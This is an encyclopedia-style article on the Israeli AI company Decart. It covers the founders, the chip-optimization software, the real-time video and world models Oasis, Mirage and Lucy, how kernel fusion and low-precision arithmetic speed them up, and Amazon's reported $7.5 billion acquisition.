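# Decart: From Its Founding in 2023 to the $7.5 Billion Sale to Amazon

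## Who founded Decart, and the computing-cost problem they took on

Decart is an Israeli AI company that develops software to make AI models run faster and more cheaply on chips from several manufacturers. It also develops models that generate or edit video in real time. Dean Leitersdorf and Moshe Shalev started the company in September 2023, and Dean's younger brother Orian counts as the third founder. On 23 November 2026, Amazon announced that it would buy the optimization software and hire the founders and their technical team. *From Bnei Brak yeshiva to a $7.5 billion exit* (Brandwein, 2026) put the deal at an estimated $7.5 billion.

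### The founders

Dean Leitersdorf, the chief executive, was 28 when Amazon announced the deal. He comes from Mevaseret Zion, near Jerusalem, but spent most of his childhood abroad. He completed the last two years of high school in one year in Palo Alto, which left him a free year before the army. According to a Forbes Israel profile, זהוראי (2026), in *שנתיים אחרי שנבחר ל-30Under30*, he used it to attempt a whole bachelor's degree in computer science at the Technion, Israel's institute of technology in Haifa, where he enrolled at 17. He earned his doctorate at 23, becoming the youngest person ever to earn one there, according to the Technion's alumni page *Dean Leitersdorf*. His three degrees took 11 semesters in total.

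Press reports sometimes get his age wrong. Ynetnews' *We could have built a great company to sell to Nvidia* gives his age as 23 when Decart was already valued at $500 million, which seems to confuse his age then with his age at graduation. He has told an interviewer that he was three months old when Google started, in September 1998, so he was 26 at the time of that valuation.

His research is relevant to what Decart later sold. It concerned computations too big for one machine, where many computers each hold part of the data and passing messages between them is the slow step. A matrix (a grid of numbers) is sparse when most of its entries are zero, and an algorithm can save time by not multiplying the zeros or sending them between computers. The Technion credits him with the fastest distributed algorithms for multiplying sparse matrices for several years in a row. His thesis on the subject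 shared a 2023 dissertation award in distributed computing. Sequoia Capital, one of Decart's investors, wrote in *Partnering with Decart* that it took first place, but the *Doctoral Dissertation Award* list on the site of DISC, a conference in the field, has two winners for that year.

He did much of this while serving in the Israeli army. He enlisted at 19 and worked as a researcher in Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit, where he received the Israel Defense Prize for classified work. He then held a postdoctoral post at the National University of Singapore.

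Shalev, 39, the chief product officer, grew up in a Haredi (strictly Orthodox) family in Bnei Brak, the second of eight siblings. He studied at a yeshiva, a religious academy, which left him with almost no grounding in ordinary school subjects. He worked in a shop, produced events, caught up on his matriculation exams and began a degree in accounting. In 2010 he ran into a Haredi acquaintance in uniform who had joined Unit 8200 through a program called Bina Beyarok. Shalev applied, though by his own account he knew nothing about computers, and dropped accounting to enlist.

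CTech's *Former Unit 8200 commander Yossi Sariel joins AI unicorn Decart* gives Shalev's time in Unit 8200 as 13 years. In the interview that Brandwein draws on, Shalev spoke of almost 14 years in the army as a whole, and his own account is safer to rely on. He began with a software-testing course and a posting to a different intelligence unit, 9900, and also served in the intelligence arm of the commando unit Sayeret Matkal. He finished his service as right-hand man to Sariel, then the commander of 8200, who joined Decart's management in early 2026.

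Dean and Shalev met in a hallway conversation in the unit in mid-2021, according to Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies. They seem to have worked closely together in the army for less than the "several years" Sequoia describes, since Dean had left the service and gone to Singapore by August 2023. That month he called Shalev and told him that they had to get into AI. They registered the company in September, and the investor Oren Zeev provided the first funding the same month, according to The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders*. Both events came before the outbreak of war in October, although Forbes Israel links the founding to it.

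Orian Leitersdorf, 23, is the chief scientist. He broke his brother's record as the youngest person to earn a doctorate at the Technion, probably at 22, the age that other profiles give. A Sequoia partner said in November 2024 that he had done so at 21, but that same month the Technion's *Multipurpose Memory* (2024) described him as 21 and "soon to be" the university's youngest doctor. He specialized in computing inside memory and led work on a software library that turns ordinary Python commands into operations the memory carries out itself, without sending the data to a processor. The brothers had already published together on the subject, and dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a joint paper from 2023 on in-memory arithmetic.

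Orian can fairly be called a co-founder now, but it is doubtful whether he was one in 2023. Contrary Research lists him as a founder, but Decart's own launch announcement of October 2024 named only Dean and Shalev, and Globes' *Anthropic acquisition to make Decart founders billionaires* (2026) dates his arrival on the founding team to 2025. NEWSru.co.il's *TheMarker* (2026), a Russian-language summary of an Israeli newspaper's investigation, offers a reason for the omission: Orian was still a soldier in September 2023, and army rules forbid soldiers to take private paid work without special permission. What he did for the company in that period is unknown.

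Dean and Shalev, the two who were certainly there at the founding, divided the work clearly. "We're both strong executors, but we dream differently," Shalev said. Dean set the technical direction and talked about the future. Shalev, who was more than ten years older and used to running things inside a large organization, turned that into products and operations.

### Why AI models cost so much to run

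A trained AI model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. To use it, a computer repeatedly multiplies grids of those numbers by grids of input. An ordinary processor handles only a few of these multiplications at once. An AI accelerator, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or Amazon's Trainium, has thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Accelerators are expensive, and whoever owns or rents one pays for every hour, even when it sits idle.

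Developers pay for computing in two stages, training and inference. Training sets the model's parameters. The developer feeds the model examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, repeating this an enormous number of times, often on thousands of chips that must stay synchronized. In the announcement that ended its year of secrecy, Decart (2024) cited a Stanford estimate of $191.4 million for training a single Google model, Gemini Ultra. Inference runs the finished model with its parameters fixed. Each answer or frame of video needs only a small fraction of the arithmetic that training took, but the cost recurs with every use. According to Contrary Research, a handful of laboratories spend on training in bursts, while spending on inference grows with the number of users and never stops.

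A good part of that money pays for time that chips spend waiting for data. Over the decades, processors have sped up much more than the links that carry data to them from memory. Engineers call this the memory wall, and it was the problem behind Orian's doctoral research. It is bad for inference that serves one user at a time, because the chip may have to fetch billions of parameters and do only a little arithmetic with each.

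In training, the chips also wait for one another, and when one machine fails the whole run can stop. In a late-2024 Sequoia Capital interview, *Decart’s Dean Leitersdorf on AI-Generated Video Games and Worlds*, Dean Leitersdorf said that a training run on a rented cluster would crash every few hours. One machine might fail because of dust on a cable between two others, he said, with no error message to point to the cause. His team kept an internal document of about 200 pages on what can go wrong. He was selling the remedy, so his claim that nearly the entire industry had these problems calls for some skepticism, but the faults he described are specific and believable.

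The usual measure of this is utilization, the arithmetic a chip does for the model divided by the most it could do in the same time. Nobody reaches 100%. One figure near the upper end comes from an executive at Annapurna Labs, the Amazon subsidiary that designs Trainium. Pulse 2.0's *Decart* reproduces his statement, which praises Decart, a partner, for exceeding 80% on his company's Trainium3 chip with one of its later video models.

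Take a company whose fleet of accelerators costs $100 million a year. At 30% utilization, $30 million of that buys useful arithmetic and $70 million buys idle capacity. At 60% the same fleet does twice the work for the same bill. If the company has no use for the extra work, it can give up half the chips and do what it did before:

- At 30%: $100 million a year for a given amount of work.
- At 60%: $50 million a year for the same amount.

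(This ignores electricity, although a busy chip draws more power than an idle one.) The saving recurs every year and grows with the size of the fleet, so an outside supplier can charge millions for better software.

A fleet that starts at 30% utilization can improve by a factor of 3.3 at most, because utilization cannot exceed 100%. Decart advertised a tenfold gain in efficiency. Unless the customer started at 10% or less, some of that gain has to come from something other than better use of the chips, such as redesigning the model to need less arithmetic. Leitersdorf said that real-time video required changes to both the model and the low-level software.

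High utilization on one chip also does not carry over to another. The programs that run on an accelerator, called kernels, split each multiplication into pieces that fit that chip's fast memory and keep its arithmetic units busy. Programmers write kernels for Nvidia's chips in CUDA, Nvidia's own programming system, and a CUDA kernel does not run on a TPU or a Trainium. A compiler, which translates a model into instructions for a given chip, can produce a working replacement, but the pieces may be the wrong size for the new chip's memory, leaving its arithmetic units idle again. Until someone redoes the tuning, a cheaper chip from another maker may not cost less per frame or per answer, and the customer stays with Nvidia.

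### The first year

Decart's first product was a software layer designed to reduce GPU waste, later named the Decart Optimization Stack (DOS). It sped up training and inference and kept long training runs from failing. Huxiu's *世界模型小天才，套现500亿离场* (2026), a Chinese account of the company, traces part of the software to Dean's research as a student and dates the first licensing contract, worth several million dollars, to three months after the founding. That would be around December 2023.

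The buyers were cloud providers and AI laboratories that Decart did not name. Amazon was probably not among them, since it says it has worked with Decart only since 2025. The company operated in secret for its first year and revealed itself publicly on 31 October 2024, when CTech's *Sequoia-backed Decart raises $21M in Seed funding to pioneer scalable, cost-efficient GenAI* reported that it had 25 employees.

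Decart said in its launch announcement that it had become profitable within a few months and had generated "millions in revenue". Forbes Israel later wrote of tens of millions within a year of the founding. The lower figure is the better one to use because it dates from the time, and Decart had every reason to announce the larger one if it could. Both figures trace back to Decart, which has published no accounts. Even the lower figure is unusual for a company of 25 people in its first year, and this revenue meant that the founders did not depend on investors to pay for computing time.

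They wanted that time for their own models. Dean told Sequoia that when he and Shalev were setting up the company, they saw three very large businesses to build in AI: a chip maker to rival Nvidia, a new cloud provider to rival Amazon's, and a maker of new kinds of consumer experience. They picked the third, with the chip maker a strong second. Optimization software was not among the three, and in December 2024 Dean called it a cash cow, meant to fund the company while it worked in secret.

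Besides ambition, there was a business reason for this order. Dean expected the advantage in optimization to be temporary. Nvidia would make its chips and code more stable, cloud providers would fix their storage and cabling problems, and in a year or two everyone would have much of what Decart had. A temporary lead is most valuable to a company that quickly uses it to build something longer-lasting, such as a product with a large audience. Real-time video was a natural choice because a model that responds to a player's keystrokes has to produce each frame within milliseconds. Efficient software made such a product possible as well as cheaper. It also made experiments faster. By Dean's account, Decart's first public model, the playable video world Oasis, trained in 20 hours, compared with about two weeks for similar models at other laboratories.

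How early the founders settled on this is less certain than they later suggested. Everything they have said about their original intentions dates from the launch of Oasis or later, when the work had already turned out well. Contrary Research describes the initial plan as only a broad idea of doing something revolutionary in generative AI, and Sequoia says the pair began with training and inference, then applied the results to products. About half the investors they approached in mid-2024 liked the technology but said they did not understand what the end product was. The evidence seems too weak to say that video was the plan from the start.

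## The real-time video and world models, 2024–2026

Decart released its first model, Oasis, on 31 October 2024, the day the company came out of secrecy. On a web page, players could walk, jump, pick up objects and break blocks in what looked like Minecraft, the building game made of cubes. A neural network, rather than game code, drew each frame from the previous frames and the player's keyboard and mouse input.

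Decart built Oasis with Etched, a startup developing Sohu, a chip for transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots. Decart and Etched's *Oasis* (2024), the technical post that came with the demo, gives a speed of 20 frames a second. Decart added in a separate post that this was at 360p (360 lines high) on Nvidia's H100 chips. The companies also published the code and a smaller, 500-million-parameter version of the model that people could run on their own computers. They expected Sohu to raise the resolution to 4K, but Decart's later models ran on chips from Nvidia and Amazon.

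### How Oasis makes a frame

To learn what a key does, a model needs video labelled with the keys the player pressed, but ordinary gameplay recordings lack those labels. Dean Leitersdorf said in his interview with Sequoia Capital that Decart's staff recorded themselves playing for a while, then used the recordings to train a small model that infers the action from the picture. They used that model to label the rest of the data.

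Oasis has two parts, an autoencoder and a diffusion transformer. The autoencoder compresses a frame into a much smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and can expand a latent back into a picture. The diffusion transformer produces new latents. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images, so it can start with pure noise and clean it up over several passes until a new image appears. Some of the transformer's layers relate the parts of one frame to each other, and the layers between them relate each frame to earlier ones.

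*The Batch*-style summaries of AI papers tend to skip the details, but *No Game Engine Required* lays out the sequence clearly:

1. The autoencoder compresses the recent frames into latents.
2. The system adds some noise to them and appends a latent of pure noise, which stands for the next frame.
3. The transformer takes these latents and the player's input, and removes the noise over several passes.
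4. The autoencoder expands the new latent into a picture for the player.
5. The new frame joins the recent frames, and the cycle starts again.

Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora worked on all the frames of a clip together, so early frames could depend on later ones. A game cannot do this because its later frames depend on actions the player has not yet chosen. Decart therefore trained Oasis with Diffusion Forcing, a method by Boyuan Chen and colleagues that gives each frame of a training video its own noise level. This trains the model to clean up a very noisy frame that follows nearly clean ones, as it must during play.

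Decart called Oasis the first real-time, open-world AI model. The claim depends on "open-world", because an earlier system, GameNGen, had already imitated the shooting game Doom in real time. Decart cites the GameNGen paper, *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, by Valevski and colleagues.

### The time budget

At 20 frames a second, the system has 50 milliseconds for each frame. Decart reported an inference time of 47 milliseconds but did not publish the number of denoising passes or the decoding time. If decoding took 7 milliseconds, the remaining 40 would allow ten passes of 4 milliseconds each or four passes of 10. A developer can meet the deadline by making each pass faster or by training the model to use fewer passes.

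Network delay lengthens the wait between pressing a key and seeing the result, but it need not lower the frame rate, because the server can start on the next frame while the last one is still travelling. If a signal takes 30 milliseconds each way, the wait is at least 30 + 47 + 30 = 107 milliseconds. The Decoder's *AI generated game Oasis now turns images into playable 3D worlds* (2024) quotes a claim of "zero latency", which cannot be literally true.

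Decart and Etched also described Oasis as over 100 times faster than Sora and similar models. Those models took 10 to 20 seconds to make one second of video, and Oasis took one second, so by that measure it was 10 to 20 times faster. The larger figure seems to come from comparing the other models' time for a whole second of video with Oasis's time for a single frame.

### Why errors pile up

Because each new frame becomes input for the next, a slightly wrong shadow or texture can carry over and get worse. After enough frames, the picture no longer resembles anything in the training data, and the model has no good basis for generating the next frame.

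A simple calculation shows how much depends on repairing old errors. Suppose each frame introduces an error of size 1 and keeps a share *r* of the error in the frame before:

new error = *r* × old error + 1

If *r* is 1, the model copies every flaw, and the error reaches 1,200 after a minute at 20 frames a second. If *r* is 0.9, the model removes a tenth of the old error in each frame, and the total never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. Real flaws in a picture can't be measured by one number, but a modest repair in every frame can be enough to keep the stream stable.

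In Oasis, Decart tried to achieve this with a method it called dynamic noising. During the first denoising passes, the system adds noise to the earlier frames, which hides their small flaws but leaves the broad outlines. It gradually removes the noise in later passes so that fine detail can carry over into the new frame. The model can handle noisy frames because its training method, Diffusion Forcing, included them.

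### Users and critics of Oasis

Oasis can lose the world it is showing even when the picture is stable. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted in *Genie 2* that whenever a player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, Oasis lost the player's previous location and generated a new world. This happens because Oasis has no map or list of blocks, only a limited number of recent frames. If it could use 40 frames, for example, two seconds of looking at the sky would replace all of them.

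Players called Oasis "dementia Minecraft", according to Know Your Meme's *AI-Generated Minecraft*, and posted videos of the glitches. Others objected to the imitation. 80 Level complained in *This AI-Generated Game Blatantly Plagiarizes Minecraft Without Crediting the Original Game Once* that the developers' papers and announcements never mentioned Minecraft. PC Gamer made much the same point in the headline *AI-generated Minecraft unveiled, showcasing AI's unlimited ability to copy things but worse*. The technical criticism was fair, and Decart had conceded most of it at launch, when it called Oasis a technical demo and listed hazy pictures, short memory and poor control of the inventory among its faults. Decart expected larger models and more data to fix most of them.

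The bad reviews did not keep people away. Huxiu reports that Oasis had a million users within 72 hours and five million within a week, but does not cite a source. The figures probably come from Decart, which ran the demo. It is also unclear whether a "user" had to play or only open the page, and how many came back. The figures suggest great curiosity about Oasis, but they don't show that it had a lasting audience.

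### Mirage and the second Oasis

In July 2025 Decart released Mirage, which redraws existing video as it plays. PetaPixel's *Mirage is the World’s First AI Video That Can Transform Live Footage* (2025) described a website and app with ready-made themes such as "Comic Book". Users could also type a description of the look they wanted and apply it to a camera feed or a game.

The model behind it, MirageLSD (for Live-Stream Diffusion), uses the same loop as Oasis with different inputs. To generate each new frame, it takes a few of its own earlier frames, the current frame of the incoming video, and the user's text. The incoming video makes forgetting much less of a problem. If a table leaves the view and returns, the video shows where it is, and the model only has to draw it in the same style as before.

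Decart also changed how it handled accumulated errors. It fine-tuned MirageLSD on earlier frames that it had deliberately damaged with flaws like those the model was likely to produce. This taught the model to correct such mistakes, whereas the noise in Oasis had only hidden them. Decart said this allowed video of unlimited length, but it admitted that the model still had a short memory, gave users little control over particular objects, and could distort shapes during extreme style changes.

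To generate video faster, Decart trained smaller models to reproduce a larger model's output in a few denoising passes instead of many, a technique called distillation. It also removed unneeded parameters and wrote faster low-level code. Decart reported under 40 milliseconds per frame and 24 frames a second, while The Decoder's *Decart launches MirageLSD an AI model that transforms live video feeds* gives 20 frames a second at 768 × 432 pixels.

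A chart on Decart's website compares Mirage's delay of 0.04 seconds with 64 seconds for Google's Veo 3. Veo 3 made clips of up to eight seconds, so it may have taken about eight seconds to generate each second of video, which would make the difference in speed much smaller than the chart suggests. Delay is still the right measure for live use, because a model that produces a whole clip at once cannot respond until it has finished.

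Decart then used MirageLSD for a new version of its game. Decart's *Oasis 2.0* describes a modification for the real Minecraft that captures each frame, sends it to the model, and shows the redrawn picture in its place. A player could set the game in Venice or on the moon while Minecraft kept track of every block. In the 2024 interview, Leitersdorf had predicted a similar division of labor, but with a second model, rather than an ordinary game, keeping track of the game's state.

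This fixed the worst of the forgetting. Sportskeeda's *Decart announces improved Minecraft generative AI game, but it's far from playable* found a clear improvement over the first Oasis, but the redrawn blocks blended into their surroundings, which made the game hard to play. Decart claimed 1080p at 30 frames a second for Oasis 2.0, while the modification's page on CurseForge, a download site, warned that the frame rate might drop and that the resolution was imperfect. Modrinth, another download site, had recorded 76,600 downloads, a count reproduced in Mado Hosting's *Oasis 2.0*. That is about 1.5% of the five million users claimed for the first Oasis. The download count comes from a source other than Decart, but the comparison is rough because the modification required a copy of Minecraft and some effort to install.

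### Lucy

Lucy began as a family of models for short clips. In October 2025 Decart's *API platform* offered two that animated still images. Decart claimed they ran six and seven times faster than comparable versions of Wan2.2, an openly available Chinese model, at the same quality and cost. A third model, Lucy Edit, could change a person's clothes or replace an object without changing the rest of the picture. *Lucy Edit*, an entry in the AI tool directory There's AI For That, dates the model to 18 September 2025. It worked on five-second clips at 720p. Decart also released a downloadable version. The sample code in Decart's *Lucy Edit Dev* loads an autoencoder of the type Wan uses, so Decart borrowed at least part of the design.

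Lucy 2.0 brought this kind of editing to live video in January 2026. Users could supply a picture of a character and appear on camera as that character while keeping their own movements and expressions. Decart's *Introducing Lucy 2* reports a speed of 30 frames a second at 1080p, which leaves 33 milliseconds per frame. The model had no 3D description of the scene and relied on what it had learned from video about how cloth folds or hands touch objects.

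For Lucy 2.0, Decart again refined its training against errors, exposing the model to its own imperfect output and penalizing it when the quality drifted. Decart said streams could now run for hours without losing a person's identity, but it gave no measurements of quality over that time.

Decart seems to have offered developers a lower resolution than the announcement promised. Its *Lucy 2.1 Realtime* specifies 720p for the next version, which came out in April 2026. A 1080p picture has 2.25 times as many pixels. Decart's *Pricing* that spring listed live editing at $0.02 per second ($72 an hour) and changing only the style at $0.01 ($36 an hour). At the editing rate, a 30-second session in which a shopper tries on a jacket would cost $0.60, and a four-hour broadcast would cost $288, a lot for most people who stream as a hobby.

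Live editing had cost the same in Decart's older price list, *Pay as you go*. The price of editing recorded video had fallen from $0.30 per second at 720p for the most expensive early model to $0.04 for Lucy 2.1.

Lucy 2.5 followed in July 2026. It could add fire, water, smoke and similar effects to a live stream, remove objects, or change an entire setting. Training a model to do this requires pairs of videos that differ only in the edit, and hardly any exist. According to Decart's *Lucy 2.5*, the company edited still images and used other models to apply each edit to a whole video.

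The new version had another defense against drift, called self-anchoring. Soon after a stream begins, the model saves a snapshot of its own output and uses it as a fixed reference. A costume in the snapshot already has the right lighting and angle, unlike in the picture the user supplied. Because the snapshot does not change, it cannot accumulate errors as the recent frames do, though presumably any mistake in it would persist.

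Decart again claimed 1080p at 30 frames a second. The *Lucy 2.5* page on fal, a company that resells access to AI models, confirms that the model was on sale at 30 frames a second and suggests using it for shopping and live advertising. By late November 2026 Decart had moved on to Lucy 2.6 and offered a faster mode at twice the standard price.

### Oasis 3 and the move to robotics

In the 2024 interview, Leitersdorf asked listeners to imagine "Oasis 3" as a magic mirror. Someone looking into it could ask for a sword, see it appear in their hand, and then ask for a bigger one. Mirage and Lucy came closer to that idea than the Oasis 3 that Decart released in June 2026, which was a driving simulator for training self-driving car software.

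In January, Decart named robotics as a core use of Lucy 2.0 because the model could turn one recording of a robot at work into many versions with different lighting and materials. In May, the company assigned Lucy to games, shopping, streaming and advertising, and Oasis to "physical AI", meaning robots and vehicles.

Decart's *Introducing Oasis 3* argues that robots have to learn by acting and seeing what happens, and that the most important situations, such as a child running into a snowy street, are too rare and dangerous to stage in real life. Conventional simulators can reproduce them, but experts need hundreds of hours to build each environment. That is a good reason to build the product, and Decart may also have had a commercial one, since vehicle developers have larger budgets than people trying a free demo. Huxiu notes that Decart has not disclosed how many customers pay for Oasis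 or how much revenue it earns from them.

Oasis 3 generates video from a user's text description of a scene and the throttle and steering commands sent by driving software. It produces views for three cameras, each 512 × 768 pixels, at 22 frames a second. Decart designed the model to keep the three views consistent with one another. The video responds to a command in under 200 milliseconds, or up to about four frames. Software that waits for each result before choosing its next action might therefore get only five actions a second.

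Decart opened Oasis 3 to outside developers on the day of its release, but the model was still labeled a preview in the company's documentation in November. The spring price list predates Oasis 3. Weights & Biases' *How Decart built Oasis 3, the first API-accessible world model* identifies the hardware as Nvidia B200 systems rented from the cloud provider CoreWeave.

A short memory should do less harm on a road than in Minecraft, because a car mostly moves forward and rarely returns to a place it just left. It could still matter a great deal if a pedestrian walks behind a parked van and the model doesn't show them coming out the other side. Decart says Oasis 3 corrects drift over sessions of any length, but a model can keep the picture sharp for hours and still lose objects from the scene.

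Oasis 3's physics is similarly in doubt. On its product page, Decart contrasts the model with CARLA and Isaac Sim, two simulators with hand-built physics engines. Those programs calculate braking from quantities such as mass and friction, whereas Oasis 3 generates what braking usually looks like. Its output may look more realistic but still get the stopping distance wrong. The important test is whether software trained in Oasis 3 drives better on real roads, and Decart reported no such test at launch.

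Nvidia chose a different design for its own driving model. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a conventional simulator keeps track of the road and the other vehicles, and the generative model only turns that information into camera images, so a vehicle hidden from view still exists in the simulator. Leitersdorf had predicted this division of work in 2024. It seems sounder for safety testing, although someone has to supply the simulated scene first.

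### Rival models

The published figures allow a rough comparison of how much picture each model produces per second.

| Model | Resolution | Frames per second | Million pixels per second | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage (2025) | 768 × 432 | 20 | 6.6 | The Decoder |
| Genie 3 (2025) | 720p | 24 | 22 | Google DeepMind |
| Oasis 3 (2026) | 3 × 512 × 768 | 22 | 26 | Decart |
| JoyAI-Video-Edit (2026) | 720p | about 30 | 28 | Its developers |
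| Lucy 2.5 (2026) | 1080p | 30 | 62 | Decart |

Lucy 2.5 is well ahead of Google DeepMind's Genie 3 if customers received the resolution that Decart announced. However, the models do different work, since Genie 3 generates a whole world for a person to explore, while Lucy receives most of its scene from a camera.

Genie 3 also addressed the main complaint about the first Oasis, that it forgot places once they were out of view. According to the abstract of the NeurIPS talk *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, Genie 3's worlds stay consistent for minutes. Decart has criticized other world models for stopping after a few minutes, but it has not published how long Oasis 3 can preserve a place out of view. On the available evidence, Google's model handled forgetting better, though Decart offered longer sessions.

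In Y Combinator's *Lucid generative simulations powered by fast world models*, the startup Lucid reported that its Minecraft simulator ran at more than 20 frames a second on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, while Oasis ran at fewer than four. Lucid had an interest in the result, and Decart had tuned Oasis for the much more expensive H100, but speed on the cheaper card would still matter to people playing at home.

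The closest rival to Lucy came from the Chinese retailer JD.com. *JoyAI-Video-Edit* reports live editing on a single Nvidia B200 at about 30 frames a second and 720p, the same resolution at which Decart sold Lucy 2.1. Its developers released the code. Decart has not said how many chips one Lucy stream needs, so it is unclear which system is cheaper to run.

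## The optimization software and how it speeds up AI chips

Lucy and Oasis both run on the Decart Optimization Stack (DOS), the company's first product, which sits between a model and the chip. According to Decart's product page, *Unlock the full potential of AI compute*, DOS tunes kernels, compilers and the runtime (the program that schedules work while a model runs) to each type of hardware. It supports Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

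Decart has published few details of how DOS does this. In *Amazon acquires key assets of AI startup Decart for reported $7.5B*, Deutscher (2026) found little more than remarks about "tuning the kernels" and "proprietary compilers". The articles listed on Decart's website (Decart, 2026) include research on video models and on attacks against language models, but no technical paper on DOS. Most public information comes from posts about the video models, and these posts don't make clear which methods a DOS customer could license and which exist only inside Lucy.

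### What Decart has disclosed

Decart's July 2025 post on MirageLSD describes its optimizations in the most detail. The company wrote "mega-kernels", which combine many small kernels into one, for Nvidia's Hopper chips, and credited a Stanford group with similar work. The same kernels also transferred data between GPUs, so that transfers could happen during the arithmetic. Decart also adjusted the sizes of the model's layers to suit the GPU.

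For Lucy 2.0, Decart ran small test programs on an accelerator to measure how many clock cycles each operation took, then designed the model around the results. In July 2026, Decart added lower-precision numbers, deeper kernel fusion, and a way to skip redundant parts of attention, the operation that relates the parts of a transformer's input to one another.

The May 2026 announcement of DOS 2.0 mentions Decart's own compilers, and Decart said the software fits into a customer's existing systems without replacing them. Deutscher notes that it is unclear whether Decart's compilers are meant to replace the ones that chip makers supply. Decart has not released the DOS source code or said how much each technique contributes to the total gain.

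### Why chips wait for memory

The methods are common engineering practice, and most of them work around the memory wall. Amazon's Trainium3 can do 2.52 quadrillion calculations a second with 8-bit numbers. Its main memory delivers 4.9 terabytes a second, according to GeekRadar's *Why Amazon wants Decart’s software for Trainium, in milliseconds* (2026). That works out to about 514 calculations per byte. If a kernel does fewer than that with each byte it fetches, the arithmetic units have to wait for data.

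Multiplying two large grids of numbers can meet that threshold because the kernel uses each number many times. Simpler operations, such as adding a constant to every number in an array, cannot meet it. That addition takes only one calculation per number, but the kernel still has to read the whole array and write it back.

Suppose a model performs three such operations on a 1-gigabyte array. It multiplies every number by a constant, adds another constant, and replaces negative results with zero. With a separate kernel for each operation, the chip does this:

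1. The first kernel reads 1 GB from memory and writes 1 GB back.
2. The second reads that result and writes its own, another 2 GB.
3. The third does the same, which brings the total to 6 GB.

A fused kernel loads a small piece of the array into the fast memory beside the arithmetic units, performs all three operations there, and writes only the final result before moving to the next piece. Over the whole array, it reads 1 GB and writes 1 GB, for a total of 2 GB.

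| Chip | Memory speed | Three kernels (6 GB) | One fused kernel (2 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 3.35 TB/s | 1.79 ms | 0.60 ms |
| Trainium3 | 4.9 TB/s | 1.22 ms | 0.41 ms |

(The H100's memory speed comes from Desigeek (2026). The times assume that memory runs at its full rated speed, which real programs rarely reach, and that the arithmetic fits within the time for moving the data.)

In this example, the fused kernel on the older H100 finishes in half the time the separate kernels take on a Trainium3. Fusion saves 0.82 milliseconds on the Trainium3. A video model that ran such a sequence 20 times per frame would save about 16 milliseconds, about half the time available for each frame at 30 frames a second.

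Fusion has limits. If the second operation needs the sum of the whole array, it cannot start until the kernel has read every piece. A longer fused kernel also has to hold more intermediate results in the fast memory, which is small.

Starting and stopping kernels wastes time too. Hazy Research's *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* (2025), the Stanford work that Decart credited, tested a small language model producing one stream of text on an H100. Two popular open-source programs used at most half of the available memory bandwidth. They split each pass through the model into about a hundred kernels, and the chip did no useful work while one kernel shut down and the next started.

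A mega-kernel removes most of those gaps. Kfir Aberman, who leads Decart's San Francisco office, wrote in Techzine's *How our team optimizes infrastructure for minimal AI video processing latency* that a single mega-kernel sped up processing "by an order of magnitude". Aberman gave no measurements. A program that already used half the bandwidth, as in the Stanford test, could at most double its speed this way.

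### What a compiler chooses

A compiler can do much of this automatically. It decides which of a model's operations to fuse, how much data to load at a time, what to keep in fast memory, and in what order to run everything. These choices affect each other. For example, loading data in larger pieces takes fewer trips to memory but leaves less room for the intermediate results of a long fused kernel. There are too many combinations to try them all, so compilers rely on rules of thumb and sometimes miss the best combination.

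A programmer who knows the chip can then write the slowest parts by hand. The gain depends on how good the compiler is. Joe Rowell of Poolside, a company that trains coding models, told an Amazon conference in December 2025 that ordinary code might get "80% of the way there" on Trainium. His team normally wrote kernels by hand for the last 10% of performance, according to Kazuya's automatic transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Rowell was Amazon's guest and was discussing language models, which Amazon's tools handled well. A model with an unusual design, such as Lucy, could gain more from handwritten code.

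### Fewer bits per number

Another way to move less data is to store each number in fewer bits. If the 1-gigabyte array holds 16-bit numbers, it shrinks to 0.5 GB at 8 bits and 0.25 GB at 4. The fused kernel on Trainium3 would then take about 0.2 or 0.1 milliseconds instead of 0.41. Many accelerators also calculate faster when numbers have fewer bits.

Using 4-bit numbers increases rounding error. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible patterns, so the formats in use give each small group of numbers a shared scale factor. In the usual 4-bit format, the largest value is 6 and the smallest above zero is 0.5. If a group contains the number 60, its scale factor must be about 10, so the smallest nonzero value it can hold is 5, and a 0.3 in the same group rounds to zero.

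Such errors can be visible. fal's *Serving sub-second Ideogram v4 without quality loss* reports that 4-bit numbers hurt the quality of an image model, which needed further training to repair the damage. Live video carries an extra risk because each frame feeds into the next. Decart used 8-bit and 4-bit formats in Lucy 2.5 and said they made some operations up to four times faster without affecting quality, but it published no quality measurements.

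The fourfold figure applies only to operations limited by the chip's arithmetic speed. If those operations took half the time spent on each frame, making them four times as fast would make the whole model 1.6 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.125) = 1.6).

### Lucy on Trainium

Decart's models ran entirely on Nvidia chips until the summer of 2025. Then someone from Amazon approached Dean Leitersdorf at a conference, and Decart agreed to try Trainium, according to Calcalist's *A two-year-old Israeli unicorn is quietly stress-testing Amazon’s AI future*. The company started with Trainium2 and then moved to Trainium3, according to TechBriefly. In December, Dean showed live video running on Trainium3 at re:Invent, the annual conference of Amazon's cloud division.

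In a talk that Kazuya transcribed, Orian Leitersdorf explained how Decart had moved its upcoming Lucy 2 model to Trainium. A GPU divides its work among many small units, each with a little fast memory, while Trainium has a few large cores with much more fast memory per core. This let Decart keep the model's intermediate results on the chip for the entire pass, avoiding the trips to main memory that had slowed its GPU version.

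Trainium also has separate circuits for exchanging data between chips, so the cores could keep calculating during transfers. Decart wrote the kernels in NKI, Amazon's low-level programming language for Trainium, and used Amazon's profiler to see when each part of the chip was idle. Lucy's utilization of about 80% was partly due to the hardware, since Amazon has said that Trainium can sustain 80% over long training runs without overheating.

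The claim that video is up to four times faster comes from this work. In a testimonial published by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, Dean cited early testing in which Trainium produced up to four times as many frames as "top GPUs" and cut the delay per frame from 40 milliseconds to 10. He told Calcalist that Decart had reached at most 26 frames a second on a GPU and was approaching 101 on Trainium. These are probably the same result, since 40 milliseconds per frame is 25 frames a second and 10 milliseconds is 100.

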